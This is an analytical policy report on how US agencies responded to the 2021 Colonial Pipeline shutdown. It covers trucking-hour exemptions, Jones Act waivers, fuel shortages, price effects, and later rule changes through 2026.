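FMCSA admitted in its *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) that it had no specific quantitative evidence that emergency exemptions had made roads less safe. Several trucking and fuel groups used this to argue against stricter rules. But FMCSA did not start collecting data on how companies used the exemptions until September 2021, and the data it then gathered during the pandemic were too limited to measure the effect on safety. The lack of evidence therefore does little to show whether the exemptions were safe.

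FMCSA later narrowed this relief. Since December 2023, a regional emergency declared by FMCSA or a governor has automatically lifted only the limits on drivers' hours, and for 14 days instead of 30. Other safety rules, including the ban on driving while fatigued, stay in force unless FMCSA decides otherwise. Under these rules, relief declared on 9 May 2021 would have ended on 23 May, six days after Colonial reported normal volumes, unless FMCSA had set a longer period.

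The 2023 rule also discourages emergency relief for ordinary economic problems. It generally excludes driver shortages unless they create an immediate threat to human life. FMCSA said governors had been declaring emergencies for poor reasons, in one case to increase the supply of toys before Christmas. The new definition still covers cyberattacks, but it would have made the June 2021 extension harder to justify if the remaining problem was mainly a lack of drivers.

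In January 2026, FMCSA proposed returning the limit to 30 days in its *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions; Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026). State officials and industry groups had complained that they had to request extensions before they knew how long an emergency would last. FMCSA agreed that decisions on extensions had sometimes come very close to the deadline, which left drivers unsure whether they could continue. The limit was still 14 days in mid-August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 390.23 Automatic relief from regulations*.

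A longer period of automatic relief would make planning easier, but it would also give FMCSA one less occasion to ask for data, because the agency can require companies to report on their use of the relief when it extends or modifies an exemption. In an outage as short as Colonial's, 30 days of automatic relief could cover the shutdown and most of the recovery without any reports. FMCSA can already set conditions from the first day, and requiring crash reports then would cost companies little.

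## Why two Jones Act waivers were granted and seven cargoes refused

A tanker can carry as much fuel as about 1,500 trucks, so using more ships could add far more supply than letting truck drivers work longer hours. But the Jones Act barred foreign ships from carrying fuel between the Gulf Coast and the East Coast. In May 2021 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) waived this rule for two cargoes and refused to waive it for seven others, mostly because it found that American ships could carry them. One approved cargo, about 200,000 barrels, equalled less than two hours of Colonial's flow and arrived after the pipeline had returned to normal volumes.

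### What the law reserves for American ships

The Jones Act is section 27 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920. According to *Jones Act Administrative Waivers* (2018), a law article, the act as a whole dealt mainly with the fleet the country had built during the First World War and mostly no longer needed. Section 27 allows only ships built, owned, crewed and registered in the United States to carry cargo between US ports. A foreign tanker can carry gasoline from Texas to Mexico or from the Netherlands to New York, but not from Houston to New York.

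American ships are expensive to build and crew. *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets* (Kellogg and Sweeney, 2023) cites an estimate that a voyage from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast costs up to three times as much on an American ship as on a foreign one. As a result, the East Coast buys large amounts of fuel from across the Atlantic while Gulf Coast refineries sell the same fuels as far away as Asia.

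American ships carry a lot of fuel to Florida, where the trip is short enough for them to compete with imports. In 2018 and 2019 they took about 178 million barrels of conventional gasoline a year from the Gulf Coast to the Lower Atlantic states, and about 96 percent of it went to four Florida ports. Savannah and Charleston, the ports nearest to many of the stations that ran dry in 2021, received about 4 percent. Sending more of these ships to Georgia and South Carolina could have left Florida short.

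### The national defence test

DHS can waive the Jones Act only when a waiver is "necessary in the interest of national defense." The phrase comes from an order President Roosevelt issued a few days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, as the maritime lawyer Charlie Papavizas explained during the outage in *Colonial Pipeline – What It Takes to Waive the Jones Act* (2021). The government has refused waivers for cargoes that were about to spoil, for ships that needed unexpected repairs and for companies facing prohibitive costs. It has granted short waivers after major hurricanes, including Katrina, Sandy and Harvey, almost always for petroleum.

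In May 2021, the U.S. Code's *Waiver of navigation and vessel-inspection laws* (2021) provided two ways to get a waiver. DHS had to grant one if the secretary of defense asked for it. DHS could also act without such a request, but only after the Department of Transportation's Maritime Administration (MARAD) found that no qualified American ships were available to meet the need.

Congress had tightened the rules for both types of waiver, starting with those issued after 1 January 2021. The secretary of defense now had to show "an immediate adverse effect on military operations" and explain the request to Congress within 24 hours. A waiver DHS issued without such a request could last only 10 days. DHS could extend it by up to 10 days at a time, to a total of 45 days for any one set of events. A tanker needs six or seven days to sail from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, so a 10-day waiver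 left little time to find and load a ship.

These changes largely ruled out the broad waivers of earlier emergencies. On 8 September 2017, after Hurricane Harvey damaged refineries on the Gulf Coast, the Department of Defense (2017) had the act waived for a week for all refined fuel going from four states to South Carolina, Georgia, Florida and Puerto Rico. Any company could use that waiver without applying for its own. To obtain a similar waiver during the Colonial outage, the department would have had to argue that empty filling stations were harming military operations.

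#### Whether a fuel shortage is a defence matter

The government never explained publicly why the Colonial waivers met the test. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) said only that officials had consulted the Departments of Transportation, Energy and Defense to ensure the waivers were in the interest of national defence. Winston & Strawn's *Coastal Pipeline Jones Act Waiver Post-Mortem* (2021), from Papavizas's law firm, noted that the department's statements omitted the word "necessary." It added that the government had not explained the link to national defence in earlier waivers either.

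One could argue that the shortage affected national defence, since Colonial supplied several major airports and a modern military depends on civilian fuel and transport. But section 501, the waiver law, does not define national defence, unlike the Defense Production Act, which expressly includes protecting critical infrastructure. In practice, the government has treated a serious regional fuel shortage as enough to meet the requirement. Most cases therefore depend on whether American ships are available, as did most of the requests in 2021.

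### How the government checked for ships

A company that wants a waiver applies to DHS through Customs and Border Protection, describing the cargo, the ports and the dates. MARAD asks the owners of qualified American ships whether any of them can carry the cargo. The secretary of homeland security then decides, after consulting other departments. In 2021 DHS also had to notify four congressional committees within 48 hours of receiving each request and within 48 hours of issuing each waiver.

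MARAD started a general survey of the fleet without waiting for an application. It finished on 11 May, and the next day the White House said that DHS "stands ready" to consider requests from companies that could show a lack of American ships, according to S&P Global. The White House did not publish the survey's findings. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, wanted a blanket waiver because it would be quicker.

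Vortexa analysts counted about ten foreign tankers that had recently left the Gulf Coast for the south and could in theory change course, according to FreightWaves' *US considering foreign tankers to move domestic fuel supplies*. With a blanket waiver, their charterers could have redirected them at once. Under the 2021 rules, each company had to justify its own waiver request while MARAD looked for an American alternative.

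### Two approvals and seven refusals

The first company to get a waiver had asked to move eight cargoes. DHS did not name the company, but shipping sources told reporters it was the refiner Valero. On 12 May, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas approved one cargo as "urgently needed" and refused the other seven, according to a partly redacted letter described in Argus' *US denied some Jones Act waivers in May* (2021). Argus obtained the letter under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on it a month later.

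| Company, according to sources | Cargoes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valero | 1 | Approved 12 May | Urgently needed, and no American ship could meet the dates |
| Valero | 6 | Refused 12 May | American ships available |
| Valero | 1 | Refused 12 May | American ships available; on 14 May DHS added that it would arrive too late |
| Citgo | 1 | Approved 13 May | No American ship could meet the dates |

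DHS said in its 12 May letter that it was refusing all seven cargoes because American ships could carry them "in the near term." Two days later Mayorkas wrote again about one of them. The ship would not reach a port (DHS redacted the name) until 1 June, and he said the pipeline's restart had "significantly changed the longer-term outlook." DHS may have added this reason because its first one was weak for that cargo, although the redactions make it hard to tell.

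The second waiver went to Citgo, according to shipping sources. On 12 May, Citgo had booked a foreign tanker, the *Forres Park*, to load on the Gulf Coast with an option to deliver to the East Coast (Argus' *US issues Valero Jones Act waiver, open to more* (2021)). Another fuel company, GE Warren, made a similar booking and then released the ship. Mayorkas approved Citgo's request on 13 May, the day after Colonial began its restart. By the next day the tanker was loading at Lake Charles, Louisiana, where Citgo has a refinery, according to Argus' *US issues second Jones Act shipping waiver*.

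Winston & Strawn examined the two letters MARAD issued in support of the approvals. In the letters, MARAD said that no American ship could meet the shipping dates the companies had given, but it did not explain why those dates mattered for national defence. The law also required MARAD to identify anything that could be done to make American ships available, and MARAD did not do so in the letters.

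### How American ships could be both available and booked

DHS's finding that American ships were available seems to contradict what people in the shipping market were saying. One shipbroker told Argus that companies had already booked every available American ship near the Gulf Coast that could carry refined fuel. Owners had laid up a third of the American fleet because of weak demand during the pandemic, and companies quickly chartered some of the remaining ships once they heard about the shutdown.

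A chartered tanker may not be in use, however, because the company that booked it can leave it waiting or cancel the booking. On 13 May the American Maritime Partnership, which represents US shipowners and shipyards, wrote to President Biden that this was happening. Its president, Mike Roberts, said fuel companies had "snapped up virtually all" of the American tankers that were free when the pipeline shut down. As talk of waivers grew, he said, some of these companies cancelled their charters in the hope of using foreign ships instead (FreightWaves' *US maritime group fears waiver abuse by fuel shippers*).

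If Roberts was right, a broker would have found no ships to hire, while MARAD could still have counted ships that the fuel companies controlled. A company asking for a waiver might even have had a suitable American ship under charter. Cancelled bookings would also have made ships available again after the broker's count.

The loading date also affects whether an American ship is available. A cargo ready on 13 May needs a ship already close to the refinery, but one leaving a week later could use a ship on its way back from Florida. This may be why DHS approved one of the first company's cargoes but found American ships for the others. Applicants therefore have some control over the result, because an American ship is less likely to be able to meet an earlier loading date.

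Roberts had a stake in the dispute because he was also an executive at Crowley, an American shipping company. The letter as reported named no ships or fuel companies. The early bookings were not necessarily a scheme, since a refiner that had lost its pipeline and could not count on a waiver had good reason to hire an American ship at once and to cancel when the pipeline was about to restart. MARAD could have settled much of this by publishing each ship's location, charterer and next free date as part of its survey.

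The refusals helped drivers only if American ships then carried the fuel. Roberts wrote on 13 May that, as far as his group knew, nobody had yet diverted a chartered American tanker to the East Coast to replace fuel lost in the outage. Argus did not report what happened to the refused cargoes.

### How much fuel the waivers moved

Citgo planned to ship about 200,000 barrels of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from Lake Charles to Linden, New Jersey, according to Sanicola and Heavey (2021), in *Second Jones Act Waiver Granted to Citgo After Colonial Outage*. At full capacity, Colonial carries that much in:

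200,000 ÷ 2,500,000 × 24 ≈ 1.9 hours

The size of the first company's cargo is not public. *Department of Homeland Security Issues Limited Jones Act Waiver* (Dlouhy and Jacobs, 2021) gives a typical East Coast delivery as about 300,000 barrels. If this one was typical, the two approved cargoes came to about 500,000 barrels, or less than five hours of Colonial's flow. At that size, the seven refused cargoes would have come to 2.1 million barrels, or about 20 hours of flow. They could have made a noticeable difference to the five-and-a-half-day outage, but only if they had arrived in time.

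The *Forres Park* delivered its cargo to New Jersey in late May, at least several days after Colonial reported normal volumes on 17 May. DHS had refused another cargo partly because it was not due until 1 June, perhaps only a few days after the *Forres Park* delivered. But when Mayorkas approved Citgo's request on 13 May, he could have expected the ship to arrive around 21 May.

Linden, near New York Harbor, was also far from the worst shortages, and gasoline stocks there had barely fallen. Argus described the delivery as a diesel cargo and did not mention the gasoline and jet fuel in Citgo's plan. Diesel was more useful than gasoline to New York, where stocks of diesel and fuel oil had fallen further, but it did not ease the gasoline shortage in North Carolina.

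### What the law costs in ordinary years

Kellogg and Sweeney wrote the most detailed study of the Jones Act's effect on East Coast fuel prices. They asked what would have happened in 2018 and 2019 if foreign tankers had been free to carry fuel from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast. They estimated the cost of these voyages from what foreign tankers charged to carry Gulf Coast fuel to Canada, Mexico and Panama.

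Gasoline cost on average $2.19 a barrel more in New York than on the Gulf Coast. A foreign tanker could have made the trip for about $1.84 a barrel, leaving a gain of 35 cents. The trip to Port Canaveral, Florida, would have cost $1.23 a barrel. For each month, Kellogg and Sweeney modeled redirecting Gulf Coast exports to the nearest part of the East Coast first, then farther north until the trip was no longer profitable or there was no fuel left to redirect.

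In their model, prices fall only where Gulf Coast fuel replaces all the imports, because otherwise the last barrel still comes from abroad and sets the price. This usually happened in the Lower Atlantic but rarely happened with gasoline farther north. The results are small at the pump:

| Change without the Jones Act, cents per gallon | Gasoline | Jet fuel | Diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Atlantic | −1.8 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
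| Whole East Coast | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Gulf Coast | +0.7 | +0.05 | 0 |

Consumers across the two regions would have gained $769 million a year, while producers would have lost $367 million. Kellogg and Sweeney (2025) reported the same figures in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. They think the long-run savings would be larger, partly because their model keeps supply and demand fixed and leaves out reformulated gasoline, which is about a third of East Coast gasoline use.

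A 2019 study by Hernández and colleagues, which Kellogg and Sweeney review, put the total gain from lifting the act for petroleum products at $759 million a year. In 2022 JPMorgan estimated that a suspension would lower East Coast gasoline prices by 10 cents a gallon. Kellogg and Sweeney note that this is more than the entire price gap between the two coasts for almost all of 2015 to 2021, although the gap was much wider in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

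These studies offer little evidence about an outage. Kellogg and Sweeney assume that Colonial is running at full capacity, and the savings they estimate come from cheaper routine trade. The study closest to the events of 2021 is Mark Gius's 2013 paper on gasoline prices during the waivers after Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. He found no clear evidence that the waivers lowered prices, but a hurricane disrupts so much else that a small effect would be hard to detect.

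### The case against the law, and for it

The best argument against the Jones Act in an emergency is that it delays deliveries. DHS did not approve the first cargo on a foreign tanker until the sixth day of the outage. Without the law, a refiner could have loaded a foreign tanker on the first weekend and had the fuel in New York by about 15 May, or in Savannah sooner. Many southern stations were still short of gasoline then. The fuel would have come from the Gulf Coast's surplus and arrived sooner than a cargo from Europe.

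Defenders answer that the country needs its own ships and trained crews in wartime, and that this fleet cannot survive if cheaper foreign competitors take the work. Shipowners have spent billions of dollars on American-built ships because the law reserves this market for them. If the government lifts the rule whenever freight rates rise, owners lose the income that would help pay for those ships. Roberts also warned about "disaster arbitrage," in which traders use an emergency to move fuel cheaply whether or not anyone urgently needs it. In 2021 his group said it did not object to targeted waivers where there was a real need.

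Critics are right that foreign ships could have started sooner without the law, but companies would still have had to find them, load them and truck the fuel inland. Defenders need to show that the law maintains a useful fleet. Laid-up tankers may be valuable in a long war, but they are little help in a six-day outage. Kellogg and Sweeney cite a 2020 study by William Olney, who found that the number of qualifying ships had declined since 1920 and concluded that the law had substantially reduced domestic shipping.

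The disagreement is partly about what a domestic fleet is worth. Kellogg and Sweeney estimate that applying the Jones Act to fuel shipments has a net cost of about $400 million a year, but they do not estimate the value of the security benefits. Someone who thinks the ships would be decisive in a war could accept that cost. It is harder to justify if direct payments to shipyards and crews could preserve the same fleet for less.

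### How Congress tightened the test again

The next waiver dispute came in September 2022, when BP asked to deliver a cargo from the US mainland to Puerto Rico after a hurricane. DHS approved the request and later approved one for a cargo of liquefied natural gas. In both cases the companies had applied after their foreign ships had left the mainland, according to gCaptain's *MARAD Letter Reveals New Details About Latest Unusual Jones Act Waiver*. MARAD's head, Ann Phillips, called this "novel and problematic" because her agency could not realistically offer an American ship for a cargo already at sea.

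The day after the first approval, the shipowners' group American Maritime Partnership objected in *BP Jones Act waiver* (2022). Congressional leaders then wrote to the administration that the company "appeared to be gaming" the process, in a letter published by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2022). That December, Congress changed the rules for waivers issued without a defence request. The table compares the new rules with those that applied to Colonial, using the current U.S. Code text in *46 USC 501 (b) Waiver of Navigation and Vessel Inspection Laws*.

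| | May 2021 | Since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that national defence requires a waiver | The head of the agency, here DHS | The president |
| Minimum wait | None | 48 hours after DHS publishes the request |
| What a waiver covers | Whatever terms DHS sets | Specific ships |
| Foreign ships already loaded with the cargo | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Public explanation of a refusal | Not required | Within 48 hours |
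| Maximum total length | 45 days | 45 days |

The test still uses the same words about national defence, but waivers would be handled differently if the Colonial outage happened again. The public would learn about refusals within two days instead of waiting for a journalist to obtain the letters. A company could no longer load a foreign ship before applying for a waiver. But the 48-hour wait would also delay urgent cargoes, and in 2021 two days was more than a third of the outage.

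### The waiver of 2026

The stricter rules of December 2022 did not apply to waivers requested by the secretary of defense. On 17 March 2026, during the war with Iran, DHS issued one at the request of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. It was to last 60 days (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *Implementation of Jones Act Waiver Issued to the Department of War*, 2026). It covered about 659 products, including crude oil, gasoline, coal and fertiliser, according to Rigzone's *White House Extends Shipping Waiver to August*. Companies did not need separate approval for each ship.

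DHS has since extended the waiver three times, most recently until 14 February 2027, which would bring it to almost eleven months. By the first extension, it was the longest and broadest since the Second World War, according to The Maritime Executive's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver, Drawing Outrage From Industry* (2026). The 45-day limit does not apply because the law sets no time limit for waivers that the military requests.

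It is much less clear whether the waiver meets the test of an immediate adverse effect on military operations. The United States was at war, so the military connection was stronger than it had been for Colonial. But the administration justified the waiver largely by its effect on energy markets. Haynes Boone's *Jones Act Shipping Rules Relaxed Under New 60 Day Waiver* identified this as a legal weakness. It is especially hard to see how a shortage of American ships to carry fertiliser could immediately harm military operations.

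Opponents in Congress also argued that the waiver had failed. A June letter from the Office of Rep. Carbajal (2026) took the continued rise in fuel prices after the waiver began as proof that the Jones Act had not significantly raised them. But prices might have risen even more without the waiver. Estimates of the savings are better evidence that the effect was small. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, expected the waiver to save three cents a gallon on the East Coast, and analysts quoted in MarineLink's *Trump's Revised Jones Act Waiver Gets Mixed Reception* also expected savings of only pennies.

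The effect on shipments was larger. By November the White House estimated that foreign ships had moved 90 million barrels under the waiver, including 27 million barrels of gasoline (PortNews' *Trump extends US Jones Act waiver for foreign ships* (2026)). California received 23 million barrels of products this way, compared with 8 million over the same period a year earlier. Foreign ships also took American propane to Puerto Rico. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counts the propane shipments among its best evidence for repealing the act, because the American fleet lacks ships suited to carrying propane in bulk (Biz New Orleans' *Jones Act Extension Rekindles U.S. Maritime Debate*).

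The early months of the 2026 waiver also suggest that a blanket waiver in 2021 would have delivered little before Colonial restarted. Companies made little use of the 2026 waiver at first, partly because foreign tankers were scarce. In the first five weeks they moved about nine million barrels, or roughly 240,000 a day nationwide, which is less than a third of the gasoline that the five states most dependent on Colonial had lost each day. Tankers may have been easier to find in 2021, when the pandemic had reduced demand, but deliveries before the restart would probably still have been small.

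#### The return of case-by-case review

From 17 August 2026 the government resumed reviewing individual voyages, in a process similar to the one it used during the Colonial outage. A company must describe the ship, cargo and dates and explain how the voyage serves national defence. MARAD then asks American shipowners whether they can carry the cargo, and they normally have 24 hours to answer (U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Updated Guidance #4* (2026)). The Department of War makes the final decision, whereas DHS made it in 2021.

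The department rejected some requests because American ships were available and others because it did not accept the defence argument. The American Waterways Operators, a trade group that opposes the waiver, said foreign voyages fell by 73 percent after the reviews began, according to The Vanguard USA's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver by 90 Days* (2026). That drop is hard to reconcile with the public counts, which rose from about 208 voyages in early August to 338 by mid-November. Companies have until 10 days after a voyage ends to report it, so some of the later voyages may have loaded before the reviews started.

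## What the waivers achieved

Longer hours for truck drivers probably brought some extra fuel to the Southeast before Colonial restarted. The gasoline waivers were in effect for at most a day and a half before the restart, and the Jones Act waivers came so late that they could only speed the recovery. No published study of the shutdown estimates how much difference these measures made. Daily data from fuel terminals suggest that existing stocks and the restart itself mattered far more.

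### Which measures came in time

Colonial began its full restart at about 5 p.m. on 12 May.

| Measure | Issued | Could first deliver fuel | Relation to the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer hours for fuel-truck drivers | 9 May | 9 May | Three days before |
| Heavier trucks on state roads | 10 to 12 May, state by state | As each state acted | Up to two days before |
| EPA waiver for reformulated gasoline areas | Morning of 11 May | 11 May | A day and a half before |
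| EPA waiver for twelve states and Washington, DC | Evening of 11 May | 11 or 12 May | Less than a day before |
| Heavier trucks on Interstates in ten states | Evening of 11 May | Once a state issued permits | Less than a day before |
| First Jones Act waiver | Night of 12 May | About 19 May | A week after |
| Second Jones Act waiver | 13 May | About 21 May (delivered in late May) | Nine days or more after |
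| Third EPA waiver | 28 May | 1 June | Nearly three weeks after |
| Extension of longer driver hours | 4 June | 8 June | Nearly four weeks after |

The ships' dates are estimates for a voyage to New York Harbor, and a cargo bound for Savannah could have arrived a little sooner. The table omits DOE's tracking of supplies because tracking alone moved no fuel.

Bloomberg's *White House Faces Rising Pressure as Gasoline Shortages Grow* suggested on 11 May that the gasoline waivers might help more after the restart than before it. That is plausible, because the restart brought terminals new gasoline to blend with butane.

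Trucks were also needed after the pipeline restarted. On 13 May the North Carolina Governor's Office (2021) quoted Governor Roy Cooper as saying that there was fuel in and around the state, but tankers would need time to take it to the stations that had run short. Longer driving hours addressed this delivery delay.

### How many stations ran out, and for how long

GasBuddy's app supplied nearly all the public counts of empty stations. The table below starts with figures for 11 May from Fortune (2021) and for the next morning from CNN's *Gas stations in the Southeast run out of gas*. The later rows come, in order, from The Drive's *65 Percent of All North Carolina Gas Stations Run Dry*, *Parts Of East Coast Still Face Gas Shortages Despite Pipeline Restart*, Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021) and ABC11's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations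 continue to fall* (2021).

| Percent of stations without gasoline | North Carolina | South Carolina | Georgia | Virginia | Tennessee | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 8.5 | – | – | 7.7 | – | – |
| 12 May, 7 a.m. | 24.8 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 15 | 2.8 | – |
| 12 or 13 May | 65 | – | Nearly 50 | Nearly 50 | – | – |
| About 16 May | 58 | 50 | 43 | 33 | 27 | 88 |
| 17 May | About 50 | Under 50 | Under 50 | Under 50 | – | 69 |
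| 18 May | 47 | – | – | – | – | – |

The count for "about 16 May" is undated, but it fits ABC11's report that North Carolina had stayed in the upper 50s since that Sunday.

The shortage peaked after Colonial began restarting the pipeline on 12 May. According to *Why there are gas shortages and what it means for you* (Ramachandran and Vinopal, 2021), about 70 percent of North Carolina's stations had no gasoline on 13 May. ABC11 (2021) reported that the state's peak was 74.9 percent. In Washington, a reporter at the White House said that 10 percent of stations were empty at midday on 12 May, and the share later reached 90 percent. Comparing stations before and after 12 May is therefore a poor way to judge the response, because it would make the restart appear to have worsened the shortage.

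Nationally, the number of stations without fuel peaked at more than 16,000 out of roughly 150,000, according to The Fiji Times. It had fallen to 13,450 by 15 May and to about 8,700 by 19 May, the latter figure from DTN's *Truckers Shift to Overdrive During Colonial Pipeline Outage* (2021). At that rate of nearly 1,200 stations a day, the last of them would have had fuel again around 26 May.

Bolton, a Tennessee energy official, described a much longer recovery in *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack*, a set of slides for other officials. He recalled that stations in most states took six to eight weeks to return to normal. This is a rough recollection, since he does not define "normal" and dates the pipeline's restoration to 15 May. It could still be right if he meant full tanks and steady deliveries, because the driver shortage had been causing scattered outages since before the attack.

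### What happened to prices

The national average price of regular gasoline rose about 8 cents a gallon, from $2.962 on the first weekend of the outage, according to Hart Energy, to $3.045 on 17 May, the highest since October 2014. In the week to 17 May, the average rose 20 cents in North Carolina and just under 20 cents in South Carolina, Virginia and Georgia.

Prices had already been rising as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and GasBuddy blamed the recovery for the national increase, according to Fox Business' *Gas shortages wind down as Colonial Pipeline restarts*. Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria of the University of Kansas tried to separate the effect of the outage from that of the recovery in a paper for *Economics Letters*.

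The study used daily prices of regular gasoline by city in a difference-in-differences analysis. This method takes the price change in the affected cities and subtracts the change over the same days in cities that the shutdown did not reach. If prices rose by 10 cents in the first group and 6 in the second, for example, the method would attribute 4 cents to the shutdown. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that prices in both groups would otherwise have moved together.

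The University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) reports an estimated average price effect of 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas. It does not name the comparison cities. Prices barely responded until the end of the six-day outage. Most of the effect came after the pipeline restarted and then persisted, which is roughly what the counts of stations without fuel would suggest.

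C2ER, which compiles a cost-of-living index, made a simpler comparison using metropolitan gas prices from the American Automobile Association. Its *Effects of the Colonial Pipeline Hack on the Price of Gas* reports that prices rose 1.9 percent in the Southeast and 0.9 percent elsewhere between 12 and 21 May. On a $3 gallon, the difference is about 3 cents. But the comparison starts on the sixth day of the outage, so it misses any earlier increase. C2ER also counted Texas and New Jersey as southeastern because the main pipeline reaches them, and one of the five metropolitan areas with the largest increases was in Iowa.

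Both results reflect the shutdown with the waivers in force. A small price effect could mean that the waivers worked or that the outage was too short to move prices much, and neither comparison shows which.

Georgia's gasoline prices rose by more than 30 cents a gallon during the September 2016 outage, much more than in 2021. The gasoline waivers do not explain the difference, because EPA waived gasoline standards in 2016 too. Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* points instead to a worldwide surplus of refining capacity. Colonial's main lines had also been running below capacity for most of the previous year. In New York Harbor, one common grade of wholesale gasoline rose by less than 3 cents and then fell by more than 7 when the pipeline restarted.

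Pump prices are also a poor measure of a shortage like this one. DTN's *A Voice of Reason Amid the Colonial Pipeline Hysteria* argues that state laws against price gouging kept stations from charging what scarce fuel was worth, so they sold out. Drivers then spent time waiting and searching for fuel, which price data don't capture. Georgia's suspension of its tax of 28.7 cents a gallon through 15 May, reported by Argus Media, further complicated the figures.

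### Where the replacement fuel came from

The best evidence on deliveries comes from DTN, a data company that measures how much fuel trucks load at wholesale terminals each day. At the worst point, gasoline loadings in the Lower Atlantic states were 25 percent below the previous week's. Florida takes about a third of the region's gasoline and gets it by sea. If Florida's terminals loaded their usual amount, the other states still loaded a little over 60 percent of theirs, although most of them relied on Colonial for more than 70 percent of their supply. Much of that gasoline must have come from tanks that were already full when the pipeline stopped.

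Trucks also brought fuel from farther away. Loadings in the Central Atlantic states rose 37 percent in a week to the highest level DTN had recorded, and DTN attributed the rise partly to trucks heading south. Loadings rose 17 percent on the Gulf Coast and more than doubled in Charleston, a port with large storage tanks. In all three places, they peaked on 12 May, the day the pipeline restarted.

This pattern fits the idea that longer driving hours helped, but only for some trips. Baltimore is roughly 300 miles from Raleigh, so a round trip at 50 miles an hour takes about 12 hours of driving, one more than the normal limit. Charleston is only about 150 miles from Augusta, so a driver could make that round trip within the limit. Companies would have sent many of these trucks anyway, and some of the extra fuel loaded in the north went to local drivers who were also filling up.

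The clearest sign that the waiver of limits on drivers' hours had an effect may be from Sunday 16 May. Loadings normally drop by 20 to 25 percent on Sundays, when many drivers are off. That day they dropped by only 10 percent in the Lower Atlantic, and DTN says truckers were working overtime to restock stations. A driver who had already worked 60 hours that week could not normally have worked that Sunday. DTN's figures do not show how many drivers had reached that limit and how many had given up a day off.

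Some fuel came by sea without a Jones Act waiver. Argus Media reported that barges took gasoline from New York Harbor to the Carolinas and Georgia, where it sold at a premium. Norfolk imported the base for reformulated gasoline, which was legal there under the ordinary rules.

Much of the Gulf Coast's surplus went to the Midwest or abroad. Suppliers sent more of it to the Midwest by pipeline, according to Argus Media's *Colonial outage weighs on US midcon diesel, gasoline*. Gulf exports of gasoline and diesel averaged 1.56 million barrels a day in the first half of May, up from 1.31 million in April. One day's worth of that increase, about 250,000 barrels, was more than the entire cargo Citgo shipped under its waiver, though the period includes a week before the shutdown.

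The restart had a much more visible effect than any waiver. In Raleigh, loadings had almost stopped by 12 May. They began to surge the next day and by 15 May were 27 percent above their highest level before the outage. Charlotte recovered a few days later. Macon, Georgia, at the end of a branch line, was still short on 19 May.

### Testing the claim that the waivers worked

"These waivers are working," Regan told reporters at midday on 12 May, according to the White House transcript. As evidence, he said that states appreciated them, that they expanded supply and that they let fuel move more freely. The last two points describe what the waivers allowed, not their results, and his main waiver was less than a day old. Buttigieg, who had only early feedback on driving hours, was more careful, saying that the waivers were very new and that he would seek more feedback from companies and states.

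The fuel retailers made the same claim afterwards. In *Shut Down*, an article for the convenience stores' trade association, NACS, Kantor (2021) wrote that "the situation was improved by government action." NACS had asked for all the main waivers and had an interest in showing its members that lobbying worked. Kantor's account of how the measures could help is credible, but he gives no figures.

#### What a proper test would need

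Measuring the waivers' effect would require knowing how much fuel reached each area and how much would have reached it under the ordinary rules. Terminal records could show the amount of butane that companies blended and the amount of gasoline they sold that didn't meet the usual standards. Drivers' logs could show who worked past the limits, but FMCSA had suspended the requirement to keep logs. Even complete records would include some deliveries that companies would have made legally in another way without the waivers.

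The usual solution is to compare places that had a waiver with similar places that did not. Beatty, Lade and Shimshack (2020) made a similar comparison for hurricanes, using data on individual filling stations. Their method works because the exact time and place of a hurricane's landfall are close to random. Waivers are harder to study because agencies aim them at the areas in most trouble, so a place with a waiver tends to look worse than a place without one, even if the waiver helped.

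It is hard to tell from comparing states whether permits for overweight fuel trucks on Interstates helped. On about 16 May, 50 percent of stations were out of fuel in South Carolina, which could not issue the permits, compared with 58 percent in North Carolina, which could. South Carolina had Charleston's storage tanks and imports to draw on, and that alone could explain the difference.

A better comparison might be possible in Florida, where EPA's waiver stopped at a county line. Stations a few miles apart served similar customers under different rules. But the main waiver took effect less than a day before the pipeline restarted, so a researcher would have to find an effect in that time or separate it from the effect of the restart.

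Another approach is to measure how well trucks and ships connect one city's market to another's. Chicago Booth's *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm* describes a method for estimating this from prices. Its developers applied the method to earlier Colonial disruptions, and in principle it could show whether those connections strengthened when the rules changed.

Demand changed almost as fast as supply. National gasoline demand rose 14 percent on Tuesday 11 May, according to CNN, and the following Saturday it was nearly 15 percent below the week before. Drivers with full tanks did not need to buy more, which helped stations restock regardless of what the government did. Estimates of the surge also differ. EIA's figures implied 4.8 percent for the week, while OPIS's *Beyond Mid-May Motor Fuel Madness* (2021) calculated 8.5 percent from its own data. CBS News' *Gas prices highest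 in 6 years as panic-buying prolongs shortages* reported DeHaan's "rough guess" that panic buying did 90 percent of the damage. An error of a few points in an estimate of demand could easily exceed the waivers' entire effect.

Neither Tsvetanov and Slaria nor C2ER set out to solve this problem. They estimated the effect of the shutdown as a whole.

### Could small or symbolic relief still have mattered?

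A modest amount of fuel helps most where little is left. Midway through the week, Raleigh's terminals were loading a tenth of their normal volume. Trucking in another tenth from elsewhere would have doubled the supply, though that amount would have been tiny compared with Colonial's usual flow.

DTN's evidence that trucks drove to the emptiest markets gives this argument some support. The argument applies better to the truck relief than to the gasoline waivers, since butane is no use to an empty terminal. There is no record of who received the extra loads. A few hundred barrels may have justified the whole effort if they went to ambulances and hospitals, but the loads achieved very little if they went to drivers topping up half-full tanks.

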